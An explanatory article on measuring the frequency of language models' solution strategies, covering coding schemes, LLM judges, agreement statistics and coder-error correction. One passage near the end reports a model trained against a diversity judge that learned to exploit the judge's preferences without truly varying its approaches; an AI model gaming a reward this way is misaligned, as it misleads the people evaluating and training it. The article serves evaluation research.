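# Measuring which solution strategy a language model chooses, and what the frequencies reveal

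## What a strategy profile shows that accuracy hides

Large language models can often solve a problem in more than one valid way. Most tests record only whether the final answer is right, but some researchers also sort the responses by method and count how often each method appears. The counts are useful because two models can get the same score using quite different methods, and the difference matters when the problems change or a tool is removed.

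A *strategy* is the method by which a response reaches, or declines to reach, an answer. Asked for 47 × 36, a model might use any of four strategies. It might give a *direct answer*, replying "1692" without written intermediate steps. It might write out a *stepwise solution*, calculating 47 × 30 = 1410 and 47 × 6 = 282 and adding the two without outside help. It might make a *tool call*, a request to an outside program such as a calculator, code interpreter or search engine, and copy the result. Or it might say that it can't do the calculation reliably, or explain how to multiply and stop there, which is called *declining* and is different from refusing a harmful request.

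The strategy a response uses is separate from whether its answer is correct. A stepwise solution with a carrying error is still stepwise, and a lucky guess is still a direct answer.

These four categories are also only one way to classify responses. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, distinguish three written methods of multiplication: the column method taught at school, splitting a factor (47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36), and rounding followed by a correction (49 × 51 = 50² − 1). Whether these count as one strategy or three depends on the *coding scheme*, the list of categories and the rules for assigning responses to them. The *coder*, which applies the scheme, can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model.

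Many current models are *reasoning models*, which their developers have trained to write a long stretch of working before the final answer. That working is the *reasoning trace*, and the provider may show it, summarise it or hide it. So a bare "1692" can come at the end of two pages of arithmetic that the user never sees, and a coder who has only the reply will file it under direct answers. (Whether visible working reflects the calculation that really produced the answer is a further doubt.)

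Chance also affects the choice of strategy, so the same model can use different strategies on the same problem in different runs. This is why researchers talk about frequencies. A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every next token it computes a score z for each candidate, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one. A candidate's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the *sampling temperature*. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives an 80% chance to a token that starts the bare answer and 20% to one that starts some written working. At temperature 2 the split is about 67 to 33, and at 0.5 it is about 94 to 6. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the working never appears.

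### Two models with one score

A model's *strategy profile* is the share of its responses in each strategy category, measured on a stated set of tasks under stated conditions. If n_s of n responses use strategy s, the share of s is n_s/n.

The conditions belong in the definition because they alone can determine the result. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications in the bare form "x × y =" and cut off every response after ten tokens. That limit leaves room for little more than a direct answer, whatever the models would do with more space. The researchers note that deployed models often use tools for larger calculations.

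A strategy profile depends just as much on the tasks. *Formula-One Prompting* (2026) studies a prompt that has models write down equations before choosing how to solve a problem, and it sorts the responses into direct answers, stepwise solutions, programs and hybrids. Programs made up 31.4% of responses on a set of finance problems and none on a set of cryptography problems, while 65.3% of responses on olympiad mathematics were hybrids. Any such figure should therefore be reported with the problems it came from.

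Here is an invented example with two models, each of which answers the same 100 multiplications of two-digit numbers once.

| Strategy | Model A: responses | Model A: correct | Model B: responses | Model B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 10 | 6 | 20 | 16 |
| Stepwise solution | 10 | 9 | 70 | 69 |
| Tool call | 75 | 75 | 5 | 5 |
| Declining | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 |

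Both models score 90%. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy within each strategy, weighted by the share of responses that use that strategy, so very different shares can produce the same score.

Suppose we remove the calculator and the responses that never used it stay the same. Model B has only five responses to replace, so its score would be between 85 and 90. Model A has 75 to replace, so its score could be anywhere from 15, if it declines them all, to 90, if it solves them all another way. The profile gives that range but can't narrow it, because nobody has yet observed what model A does with those problems without the calculator.

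Longer numbers favor model A instead. A calculator handles ten digits as easily as two, but written multiplication of two ten-digit numbers takes 100 single-digit products, where two-digit numbers take 4. Balter and colleagues use a simple error model in which each elementary operation fails independently with probability p, so the chance of a correct answer after N operations is (1 − p)^N. Model B gets 69 of 70 stepwise solutions right with 4 products each. With 25 times as many products, its success rate on these solutions would fall to (69/70)^25, or about 70%. If direct answers always fail at this length and neither model changes its profile, model A scores about 76 and model B about 54. The second assumption is a big one, since models do change methods as problems get harder.

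The fall in direct answering, at least, is real. Qwen3.5-2B, one of the models that Bolton and colleagues tested, got 66.6% right on problems up to two digits by two digits and 26.5% on three by three. Balter and colleagues, who tested larger models from several companies, measured difficulty as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits. The problem 47 × 36 scores 16 by that measure, and a product of two five-digit numbers without zeros scores 100. Accuracy was often close to zero on problems that scored above 100.

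A model's choice of method can also let it succeed at a task where other models fail. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, all fairly old by now, to add a number to itself repeatedly, in sums of 5 to 300 terms. Claude 3.5 Haiku was right at every length because it recognised the sum as a multiplication and multiplied instead. Llama 3 8B began to fail at 25 terms. Gemma 3 12B passed at some lengths and failed at others, which Patil and colleagues take as a sign of inconsistent strategy use. That is plausible, but they infer it from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Counting how many of Gemma's responses used multiplication would test it directly.

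### The min model of children's addition

Psychologists ran into this trouble decades earlier, with solution times in place of accuracy. They wanted to know how young children add. According to the *min model*, a child starts from the larger number and counts up by the smaller one, the minimum of the two. For 3 + 6 the child thinks "6, 7, 8, 9". If getting started takes a seconds and each count takes b seconds, the time for m + n is

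T = a + b × min(m, n),

and a plot of times against the smaller number should give a straight line. For an early study of this kind, *Some Counting Models for First-Grade Performance Data on Simple Addition Facts*, researchers gave first graders addition problems on three days, timed each response, and concentrated on the third day, when the children knew the routine.

In *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, Siegler (1988) reports that the straight line held for groups and for individual children, in Europe and North America, and in standard and special education. He says researchers had widely accepted the min model for 15 years, but he calls it wrong, based on his 1987 study, *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies*.

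In that 1987 study, Siegler timed young children on simple additions and asked them how they had solved each problem. Averaged over all trials, the times increased linearly with the smaller number, as in earlier studies. From the times alone, he writes, he would have drawn the usual conclusion that children consistently use the min strategy. But the children reported five different strategies, most reported using at least three, and the min strategy accounted for only 36% of trials.

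Children's accounts of their own thinking may not be reliable, but the solution times support them. Siegler split the times by the strategy the child reported on each trial. When children said they had counted up from the larger number, the min model explained 86% of the variance in solution times, more than in earlier studies or in his own data before the split. For every other reported strategy, it explained less than 40%. Such a gap would be unlikely if the reports were noise.

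Average times can fit a model that describes about a third of the trials, and an invented case shows one way this can happen. Children solve 9 + 1, 8 + 2 and 7 + 3, and none of them ever counts up from the larger number. On each trial, a child either recalls the answer, which takes 2 seconds, or counts all the way from one to ten, which takes 7 seconds. Counting becomes more common as the smaller number grows, rising from 10% of trials to 20% to 30%, so the average times are 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5 seconds. These averages rise by exactly half a second for each unit of the smaller number. A researcher who had only the averages would conclude that the children count up from the larger number at half a second per count, when the increase comes entirely from the changing mix of recall and counting from one.

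The reports can be wrong. In a later study by Siegler and Eric Jenkins, seven of nine 4- and 5-year-olds discovered the min strategy over about 30 sessions, but some of them said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number. The researchers also had videotape to check the reports against. The same study shows how much a profile depends on the problems. When the children were given sums such as 24 + 3, which are tedious to count from one, their use of the min strategy rose within two sessions from 15% to 65% of the trials in which they counted, and the gain lasted after ordinary problems returned.

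Siegler (2003), in *Implications of Cognitive Science Research for Mathematics Education*, reports that the same child may use different strategies on the same problem. A first grader who meets one sum several times may recall the answer on one occasion, count up from the larger number on another and go back to counting from one on a third. Siegler's computer simulation of these choices picks each strategy with a probability equal to its strength divided by the summed strength of all the strategies. A strategy's strength depends on how fast and accurate it has been, both on that problem and in general. If the simulation picks recall and the recalled answer is too weakly associated with the problem, it picks again.

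Rahman and Shrager (2025), in *A Small Math Model*, implemented an early version of this theory as a small neural network that adds numbers from 1 to 5. The network recalls an answer when its confidence is high enough and otherwise counts on its "fingers", then learns from the result. Finger-counting rose while the network was learning to add, then declined to zero as recall replaced it. The network is much simpler than a commercial language model, but its strategy profile changed during training as the theory predicts.

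### Four things to measure

Learning can change more than the mix of strategies. In *Four Aspects of Strategic Change*, Lemaire and Siegler (1995) followed French second graders through the year in which they learned single-digit multiplication, and measured speed, accuracy and strategy use three times. They concluded that children can improve by adopting new strategies, using the most efficient existing ones more often, executing each one better, or choosing better among them. These changes correspond to four properties that researchers can measure separately in a child or a model: which strategies are available, how often each one occurs, how well each one works, and how well the choice fits the problem.

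A strategy profile shows how often a model uses each strategy, but it shows only part of the model's *repertoire*, the set of strategies it can carry out. Any strategy that appears in the responses belongs to the repertoire, while one that never appears may be missing or merely unused. In *Formula-One Prompting*, the finance responses show that the models could write programs, though the cryptography responses alone might have suggested that they couldn't.

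In *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, Lemaire and Brun found the same nine strategies among third graders and fifth graders. But individual fifth graders used more of them, while third graders tended to use only one or two. A list of strategies pooled across each grade would have hidden this difference.

To measure execution, a researcher needs to know each response's category and whether it is correct, and even then the results can mislead. In the invented table, model B gets 80% of its direct answers right and model A gets 60%. B may be better at answering directly, or it may answer directly only when the numbers are easy. Psychologists address this problem with the choice/no-choice method, which compares free choice with runs that impose each strategy in turn.

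The bare prompts used by Bolton and colleagues nearly force models to answer directly. With these prompts, the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 60.8%, beating the 2-billion-parameter model's 56.4%. When the larger model got the tens digit wrong, its wrong digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the smaller model and about 44% for random guessing. The two models may compute products differently internally, though Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that differences in training could also explain the gap. A strategy profile would not show this difference, because both models visibly used the same strategy.

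Fit is the hardest of the four to measure because it requires a standard for which strategy suits which problem. For children's addition, the standard can be the number of steps. Counting up from the larger number, called the min strategy, takes a tenth as many counts as counting from one on 9 + 1, and half as many on 5 + 5. Young children also find each count harder when they start partway up. Kindergarteners and first graders use the min strategy considerably more often on 9 + 1 and more often count from one on 5 + 5, which looks like a sensible response to these differences in effort.

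Balter and colleagues tried something similar with language models. They wrote simple formulas for the work each of their three multiplication methods takes, and assembled 1,000 problems on which one method clearly took the least: rounding for 49 × 51, splitting for 47 × 60, columns for 87 × 96. They then measured the probability two Qwen models assigned to the opening words of each method. The models favoured splitting a factor, whether problems were typed or shown as images, although the size of the preference varied with the numbers. This measures a preference before the model has solved anything. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) uses full responses, which a separate language model sorted by strategy. On a logic task, models mostly checked possible pairs one after another when there were fewer than four candidate variables, and moved towards eliminating candidates trial by trial as the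 number grew.

An overall profile can't show whether a model matches its strategy to the problem. Two models could each call a calculator on half of a set of multiplications, one for the longest numbers and the other for the shortest. Their profiles would be identical, even though the second model uses the calculator on problems it could solve unaided and guesses at the ones it can't.

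## Deciding what counts as a different strategy

A set of ten elements has 512 subsets with an even number of elements, and a model can find that number in at least two ways. It can add up the subsets of each even size: 1 with no elements, 45 with two, 210 with four, 210 with six, 45 with eight and 1 with ten. Or it can use a one-to-one mapping that adds one chosen element to every subset that lacks it and removes it from every subset that has it. This pairs each even-sized subset with an odd-sized one, so half of the 1,024 subsets have an even size.

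Both are stepwise solutions, but a mathematician would call them different methods. Whether they count as one strategy or two depends on the coding scheme, as with the written methods of multiplication. Researchers build such schemes at three levels.

### Form, method and moves

The form of a response (direct, stepwise, tool call or declining) is the easiest level to code. Software logs record tool calls, and a reader can see at a glance whether the model wrote any steps. The categories also fit almost any task. But they group all stepwise solutions together, even those that use different methods.

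A scheme that classifies solutions by method separates the two subset solutions, but it needs a coder who can follow the mathematics. Liang, Sun and colleagues (*Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning*, 2026) applied such a scheme to 4,895 competition problems, each with one human and one model solution. They prompted a language model to extract the strategies in each solution, then used rules to match them to 30 templates based on competition guidebooks. The human solutions relied more on auxiliary constructions, symmetry and angle chasing, and the model solutions more on algebra and coordinates, a difference that a scheme based on form would have missed. The gap was widest in geometry and much smaller in algebra and number theory.

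Liang and colleagues use the same 30 templates for every problem, so they can combine results across thousands of problems. But a template like "case analysis" can cover two solutions that divide a problem into different cases. Categories written for each problem, such as the families of solutions that some researchers define for competition problems, separate such solutions. However, counts for these categories can't be combined across problems, because the second method for one problem has no counterpart in the next. Only summary figures, such as the number of methods a model used per problem, can be averaged.

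The third level consists of moves inside a reasoning trace, such as checking a result, backtracking from a dead end or setting a subgoal. Many papers confusingly call these moves "strategies" too, although a model can check its work in either subset solution without changing how it got to 512. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) uses three language models to classify each sentence of a solution. One category, "strategy shifting", is for sentences where the solving model explicitly drops its approach for another. Correcting a specific error and expressing doubt without yet changing its approach are separate categories. The scheme can therefore count announced changes of method, but it doesn't identify the methods and misses any change the model makes without comment.

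### One mixed response under several rules

Suppose a model starts the subset problem by adding up cases by hand. It then writes a short program that lists every subset, runs it, and gets 512. Finally, it checks in words that 512 is half of 1,024.

Suppose a model starts solving a problem step by step, then runs a program that produces the answer, and finally checks that answer step by step. A first-strategy rule labels this a "stepwise solution". Under a last-strategy rule, the label depends on whether the check counts as a strategy. If it does, the label is again "stepwise solution", which leaves out the program that produced the answer. If it doesn't, the label is "tool call". A multi-label rule assigns both labels.

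Now take 100 invented responses: 10 direct answers, 40 purely stepwise solutions, 30 that only call a tool, and 20 mixed ones like this.

| Rule | Direct answer | Stepwise solution | Tool call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First strategy | 10 | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| Last strategy, checks counted | 10 | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| Last strategy, checks ignored | 10 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| Every strategy used | 10 | 60 | 50 | 120 |
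| Every strategy used, one vote per response | 10 | 50 | 40 | 100 |

The measured rate of tool use ranges from 30% to 50% depending on the rule, even though the responses are the same. The first-strategy rule suits a researcher who wants to know what a model tries first. A researcher who wants to know how many answers would be at risk without the program needs one of the rules that give 50%.

Exclusive labels are convenient because the shares add up to 100%, so a rise in one category always means a fall elsewhere. Allowing multiple labels preserves mixtures but gives more weight to responses with many labels. Liang and colleagues, whose solutions typically have three to five labels each, address this by giving every problem the same total weight, much as in the last row of the table. *STOP* (2026), a study of how to shorten reasoning traces, compromises by giving each segment a primary strategy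 and, where needed, a secondary one. *Formula-One Prompting* uses a "hybrid" category for mixtures, which doesn't show which method contributed most.

### One label or hundreds

An annotator can also divide the response into segments and label each one. This preserves the order of events, but percentages then measure how much of the response each strategy takes up. A response with three pages of hand calculation followed by one line of code would count as almost entirely hand calculation, even if the code supplied the answer.

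The size of the segments also matters. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) sorted the paragraphs of reasoning traces by type of mental process. About 82% of paragraphs contained exactly one type, 16% contained two and 2% contained more. Splitting 100 traces into sentences instead raised the proportion of segments with a single type from 73.2% to 89.0%, but it also raised the average number of segments to label per trace from 112 to 182. The overall distribution of types stayed broadly the same. The largest change was a rise of about 6% in one category, which the researchers attributed to long derivations being counted as many separate sentences. A change of that size is tolerable in a rough picture of one model, but differences between models are often no bigger.

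### Categories drawn from the responses

Researchers who fix their categories beforehand can compare results across studies, but they miss strategies they didn't anticipate. One widely used list has four behaviours: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining (working from the goal back to what it requires). *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) added retrieval, reframing, logical reasoning and calculation because the original four were too limited for a broader range of tasks.

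The alternative is to derive the categories from the data. *Step-Tagging* (2025) asked a language model an open question about the types of step in some traces, then merged the answers by hand into 13 or 14 categories. *NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) also had a model name the strategies it found. Across 10,000 annotated samples, a few strategies, such as self-verification, were common and many others were rare. The rare labels are hard to interpret because they may describe rare strategies or just be rare names for common ones. Merging labels by hand helps, but it brings back the researcher's own idea of what belongs together.

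Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The CoT Encyclopedia*, automated the merging. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another term for written reasoning.) They collected responses from three open reasoning models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and s1.1-32B, on three standard tests of science, general knowledge and mathematics. The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the responses and proposes criteria for telling them apart, each a pair of opposites such as "top-down" and "bottom-up". This produced 4,057 criteria.
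2. An embedding model turns each criterion into a list of numbers, so that criteria with similar meanings lie close together.
3. A clustering algorithm groups neighbouring criteria. The number of groups is the one that separates them best, which here was six, and the most central criterion in each group represents it.
4. GPT-4o writes a detailed description of both sides of each of the six criteria.
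5. GPT-4o decides, for every response and every criterion, which side fits better.

Each response thus gets one label from each of six pairs: top-down or bottom-up, focused or broad, inductive or deductive, sequential or parallel, data-driven or hypothesis-driven in its checking, and iterative or immediate in its clarifications.

Lee and colleagues compared these labels with the four fixed behaviours on the same responses. With the fixed behaviours, only two of 36 comparisons between pairs of models were statistically significant. On the mathematics test, for example, the DeepSeek model backtracked in 36.2% of responses and QwQ in 35.2%. With the six derived criteria, the DeepSeek model differed significantly from the other two in 27 of 36 comparisons. GPT-4o labelled 55.6% of the DeepSeek model's mathematics responses "broad", compared with 33.2% of QwQ's.

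The derived criteria separate QwQ from s1.1 far less well. The paper lists one large difference between them, 14.4% against 4.3% for "immediate" clarification in mathematics, but this looks like a copying error. The same two figures appear in its comparison of the DeepSeek model with QwQ, and elsewhere it gives 4.3% for QwQ and 2.8% for s1.1. The other differences between QwQ and s1.1 are tiny.

A scheme that finds more differences isn't necessarily better, since GPT-4o could be responding consistently to tone or layout. In a human evaluation, four people each looked at 25 responses. They judged the analysis based on fixed behaviours reasonable in 51% of cases, compared with 92% to 97% for the stages of the new method. But it is easier to agree that a description sounds reasonable than to choose the same label unaided.

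A training experiment gives better evidence that the criteria measure something real. Lee and colleagues trained copies of a smaller model on the same mathematics problems, posed either as multiple-choice questions or as open ones. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, which gives a difference in standard deviations and counts as large from about 0.8. Changing the format shifted results on the criteria by up to 1.5, while changing the subject matter shifted them by less than 0.2. When they blended the two models' weights in varying proportions, the share of "bottom-up" responses on the mathematics test fell steadily from nearly 85% to about 15%.

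Categories that come from the data also change with the data. On an instruction-following test, the procedure produced a new criterion about understanding the user. On safety tests, it produced criteria such as censorship against open discussion. These criteria fit the tasks better, but profiles based on different sets of criteria can't be compared. Even the subset solutions from the start of this section could easily get the same six labels, because the criteria describe a style of reasoning more than a mathematical method.

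### Categories drawn from cognitive science

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, started from theory instead. From the literature on human thinking they compiled 28 "cognitive elements" in four groups:

- 4 properties of valid reasoning, such as logical coherence;
- 5 controls over one's own reasoning, such as self-awareness and goal management;
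- 7 ways of organising knowledge, such as by cause or by time;
- 12 operations, such as verification, backtracking and backward chaining.

The corpus contains 192,212 traces from 18 models, covering text, audio and images, and 1,346 transcripts of people who thought aloud while solving problems. For each of the 28 elements, Li and colleagues wrote a definition, a list of textual signs and a scoring guide with examples, and refined them on a pilot set of human transcripts. GPT-4.1 then marked the passages where each element appeared and scored the element 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present). Elements can overlap, and one trace can show all of them.

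Longer traces tend to show more elements, so Li and colleagues multiply each score by log 368 / log w, where w is the number of words in the trace and 368 is the median length. A score of 2 becomes 1.79 in a 736-word trace and 2.27 in a 184-word trace. They chose the logarithm because each doubling of length added a similar amount to the total score.

Of the 16 text models, 13 made meaningful use of at least 25 elements, and the ranking of elements by frequency was nearly the same in every model. On 30 problems that both people and models solved, 25 of the elements were more common in the models' traces, even after the length correction. People showed more self-awareness and awareness of context. From story problems to open-ended case analyses, the models' average verification score dropped by 0.76 and the human score by 0.16. Some of the overall gap between models and people may exist because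 people who think aloud leave routine steps unsaid.

The similarity between models also may not mean that they use the same strategies. Nearly any competent solution is coherent and proceeds in order, so two models can score almost identically on such elements even when one uses coordinates and the other uses symmetry.

Li and colleagues report two measures, and the choice between them affects the findings. *Presence* is the score just described. *Allocation* is an element's score divided by the total for all 28 elements in that trace. In the human transcripts, the presence of self-awareness was similar for right (0.82) and wrong (0.88) answers, but its allocation was 4.5 percentage points higher for wrong answers, largely because those transcripts contained less of most other elements. In the models' traces, logical coherence had higher presence but lower allocation when the answer was correct.

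Lee and colleagues coded verification and backward chaining, as did Li and colleagues, but their results disagree. GPT-4o found backward chaining in about 70% of Lee and colleagues' responses and verification in fewer than 30%. In the models' traces on Li and colleagues' 30 shared problems, verification scored 0.67 and backward chaining 0.46. Two of the models, s1.1-32B and a distilled DeepSeek-R1, appear in both studies. The problems, instructions and coding model all differed, so it's impossible to say what caused the reversal, but two papers can use the same name for different categories.

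### Sequences of actions in coding traces

Neither presence nor allocation captures order, so a model that alternates between planning and checking can have the same profile as one that does all its planning first. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, therefore used the sequence as the unit of analysis.

Yin and colleagues collected 3,376 reasoning traces from two related DeepSeek models on four programming tasks: writing code, predicting what a program will output, debugging, and translating between programming languages. Two other language models divided each trace into segments and gave each segment one of eight labels: understanding the problem, designing a solution, planning the implementation, writing code, verifying, recalling knowledge, reflecting on the reasoning, or auxiliary remarks. The researchers then merged neighbouring segments with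 the same label, so the sequence *design, design, recall, design, verify, verify* becomes *design, recall, design, verify*.

Merging makes the transitions easier to see, but it changes the frequencies. In that example, verification falls from a third of the segments to a quarter, and recall rises from a sixth to a quarter.

Each task had a typical sequence of actions. With the larger model, 91.4% of the traces for writing code contained understanding, design, planning and verification in that order, possibly with other actions in between, compared with 17.0% of its traces for the other tasks. The sequences for debugging and translation were less common, appearing in 68.1% and 36.5% of those tasks' traces, but that was still several times as often as in other tasks. A simple classifier identified the task from features of the action traces about 86% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.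 Order may matter less than it seems, because the classifier's most informative features were mainly the shares of the different actions.

Yin and colleagues also compared valid and invalid traces, as judged by a panel of language models with human help in doubtful cases. When the smaller model wrote code, 46.6% of valid traces went from verifying to planning and back to verifying, against 19.6% of invalid ones. Loops between recalling knowledge and redesigning the solution appeared in 56.4% of invalid traces and 15.9% of valid ones. Invalid traces were longer, which gives any pattern more chances to occur, but length can't explain why the verification pattern was rarer in them. A bigger problem is that "valid" meant consistent and making coherent progress, regardless of whether the final answer was right, so a trace that keeps returning to its design is likely to fail almost by definition.

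### Splitting a category

The number of categories also affects any measure of how varied a model's strategies are. A simple measure is the chance that two randomly chosen responses have different labels, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each label.

Suppose model P gives 60% stepwise solutions and 40% tool calls, and model Q gives 40% and 60%. Both have a diversity of 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48. A researcher then splits the stepwise solutions into case-by-case counting and one-to-one mappings, and each makes up half of them in both models. P's shares become 30%, 30% and 40%, and its diversity rises to 0.66. Q's shares become 20%, 20% and 60%, and its diversity rises to 0.56. P now looks more varied than Q, although neither model has changed. If the researcher had instead split the tool calls into calculators and programs, again half and half, Q's diversity would have been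 higher by the same margin.

So a diversity score is meaningful only relative to a particular list of categories, and comparing models requires a list whose categories are about equally broad. Equal breadth is hard to check because there is no natural unit for how different two methods are. Automatic measures avoid the list by comparing responses directly. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested common diversity measures against a language model, calibrated with human judgements, that judged whether correct solutions to the same problem took different approaches. The common measures mostly picked up differences in wording and were unreliable guides to differences in approach. When developers trained models to keep such a measure high, it stayed high while the variety of approaches declined. The researchers then rewarded a model for approaches that the judge considered different,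 but the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences and did not broaden its range of approaches.

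## Sorting responses into categories and correcting for coding errors

After choosing categories, researchers need a coder to apply them to what may be thousands of responses. Every coder makes mistakes, and the mistakes don't reliably cancel out. If a model declines 2% of the time, a coder that wrongly marks 5% of the other responses as declining can produce a measured rate more than three times the true one.

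### Rules, people and language models

A fixed rule works well for tool calls, because a script can count them exactly from the software's logs. But the script can't identify a call's purpose, because the log looks the same whether the model ran a program to get an answer, ran it to check one it already had, or ignored the output. Rules that search the text of a response are less reliable. A search for "I don't know" misses "this can't be determined from the question" and wrongly matches "I don't know if you need the steps, but the answer is 1692".

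Trained people can work out what a step was for, but they are slow and disagree with each other. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, asked researchers to choose the better of two answers or call a tie. The two researchers whose labels they kept agreed on 266 of 400 items.

The third kind of coder is a language model used as a *judge*. It receives the response, the categories and some instructions, and returns a label. Researchers have used judges on chess, time series, grammar problems and mathematics solutions, sometimes with two AI coders in place of two people. A judge can label every response, but it may also repeat the same mistake thousands of times, such as confusing cautious wording with declining.

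Scripts, judges and human reviewers work well together. A script can count the tool calls, a judge can decide whether the answer relied on them, and the reviewers can check a sample of the judge's decisions.

### From pilot sample to audit

Coding usually starts with a pilot sample of responses from every model and type of task. The researchers read it and write a *codebook*, which explains the coding scheme with examples and settles borderline cases, such as whether a number followed by a warning counts as a direct answer.

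Two coders then label the same responses without seeing each other's labels, and the researchers measure agreement before any discussion. The coders or a third person settle the disagreements, which is called adjudication, and the researchers rewrite any rules that caused them. They repeat the process on fresh responses until agreement is good enough. After that, one coder or a judge can label the rest.

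Finally, people audit a random sample of the finished labels, ideally without seeing the judge's label or the name of the model that wrote the response. The sample has to include responses that the judge did not flag. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that look for defects in the work of AI agents, describes a batch of conversations in which the judge flagged nothing and human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, all of which an audit of flagged cases alone would have missed.

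### A questionnaire for time-series agents

In *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026) show how to build a questionnaire and choose a judge. They gave two open models, gpt-oss-120b and qwen3-next-80b, multiple-choice questions about time series, which are sequences of measurements such as daily temperatures. The models received the raw numbers, queried them with Python code, or did both.

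To build the questionnaire, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro read wrong answers by gpt-oss-120b and describe where each went wrong. Gemini then grouped its descriptions into seven kinds of error. The researchers read some of the traces themselves, reworked the categories and added questions about strategy and code.

The final version has 15 questions. One asks whether the main strategy was a statistical test, spectral analysis (looking for repeating frequencies), curve fitting, rolling statistics, simple arithmetic or something else. Another asks whether the answer rested mainly on code output, the raw numbers, hints in the question's format or something else. Most of the others are yes-or-no questions about faults, such as an unsupported assumption.

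To choose a judge, two of the researchers labelled 36 examples, three for each combination of model, set-up and dataset. They compared five judge configurations with these labels and found agreement of 86.5% to 90.3%. The best configuration was gpt-oss-120b instructed to act as an expert annotator, so they used it for the full set. It classified 47.4% of all answers as simple arithmetic. The share was still 27.9% when models could reach the data only through code. In that set-up, 93.6% of answers rested mainly on code output, which the researchers could not have determined from a log of code runs.

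Thirty-six examples are a small sample for choosing a judge. If the agreement figures pool all 15 questions, they cover about 540 labels, and the winner agreed with people on only about five more labels than the runners-up. Pooling also inflates a judge's agreement when many of the faults are rare. The judge found invented numbers in almost no answers, so a coder that always answered "no" to that question would probably have agreed with people nearly every time. Agreement on the strategy question alone would be more informative here.

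The judge also had the correct answer to each question. Of the answers that were based on raw numbers and whose strategy the judge called unsuitable, 88% were wrong, and Rechtorík and colleagues conclude that random guessing would have done better. But having the correct answers may have made the judge more likely to call a strategy unsuitable when the answer was wrong, which would produce the same pattern. Running the judge again without the correct answers would show how much they affected its ratings.

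A check against human judgment also has to cover the labels used in the analysis. In their chess study, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) compared a judge model's scores for reasoning quality with those of two experts and found correlations from 0.24 to 0.68. They sensibly excluded the judge's own outputs from the comparison. But a different model labeled the reasoning strategies, and the comparison didn't test those labels.

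### Agreement on a rare category

The two people who labelled the time-series examples had a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.565. Kappa compares the observed agreement p_o with p_e, the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random while using each label as often as before:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Rare categories can make it surprisingly low. Suppose two coders label 100 responses as declining or something else:

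| | Coder 2: declining | Coder 2: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: declining | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Coder 1: something else | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

If two coders agree on 94 of 100 responses and each uses "declining" 5% of the time, chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

Kappa is low because coders who labelled at random would also agree on "something else" most of the time. They would disagree on 9.5 responses on average, not many more than the 6 on which the real coders disagreed. If each coder had used "declining" for half the responses, random labelling would produce 50 disagreements on average, and 6 disagreements would give a kappa of 0.88.

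Kappa is also unstable with so few cases. If one disagreement of each kind had been an agreement, giving 3 shared "declining" labels and 93 shared "something else" labels, kappa would have been 0.58.

Kilem Gwet proposed another measure, *AC1*, which uses the same equation with a different chance term. Gwet assumes that coders label at random only the responses they find hard, so uneven category frequencies don't imply a lot of chance agreement. For two categories, the chance term is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of responses the coders assign to one of them. Here that is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.93. When each category gets half the labels, AC1 and kappa are equal.

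An AC1 of 0.93 is a reasonable summary of agreement across all 100 responses, but a poor reason to trust these coders' use of the "declining" label. They applied it ten times between them, and only four of those uses were on responses where both applied it. This 40% agreement on the category is easier to interpret than either coefficient, and researchers interested in a rare strategy should report it.

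### From the observed rate to the true rate

To estimate how far a frequency is off, researchers need two rates that agreement figures don't provide, both measured against labels they accept as correct. *Sensitivity* is the share of declining responses that the coder marks as declining. *Specificity* is the share of other responses that the coder leaves unmarked.

If a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 labels 1,000 responses, of which 20 decline, it correctly marks 18 of the 20 as declining and wrongly marks 49 (5%) of the other 980. The observed rate is therefore 6.7% (67 in 1,000) when the true rate is 2%, and almost three quarters of the marked responses are false positives.

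Working backwards gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which comes from medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%. The correction recovers the rate but doesn't show which 18 of the 67 marked responses really decline.

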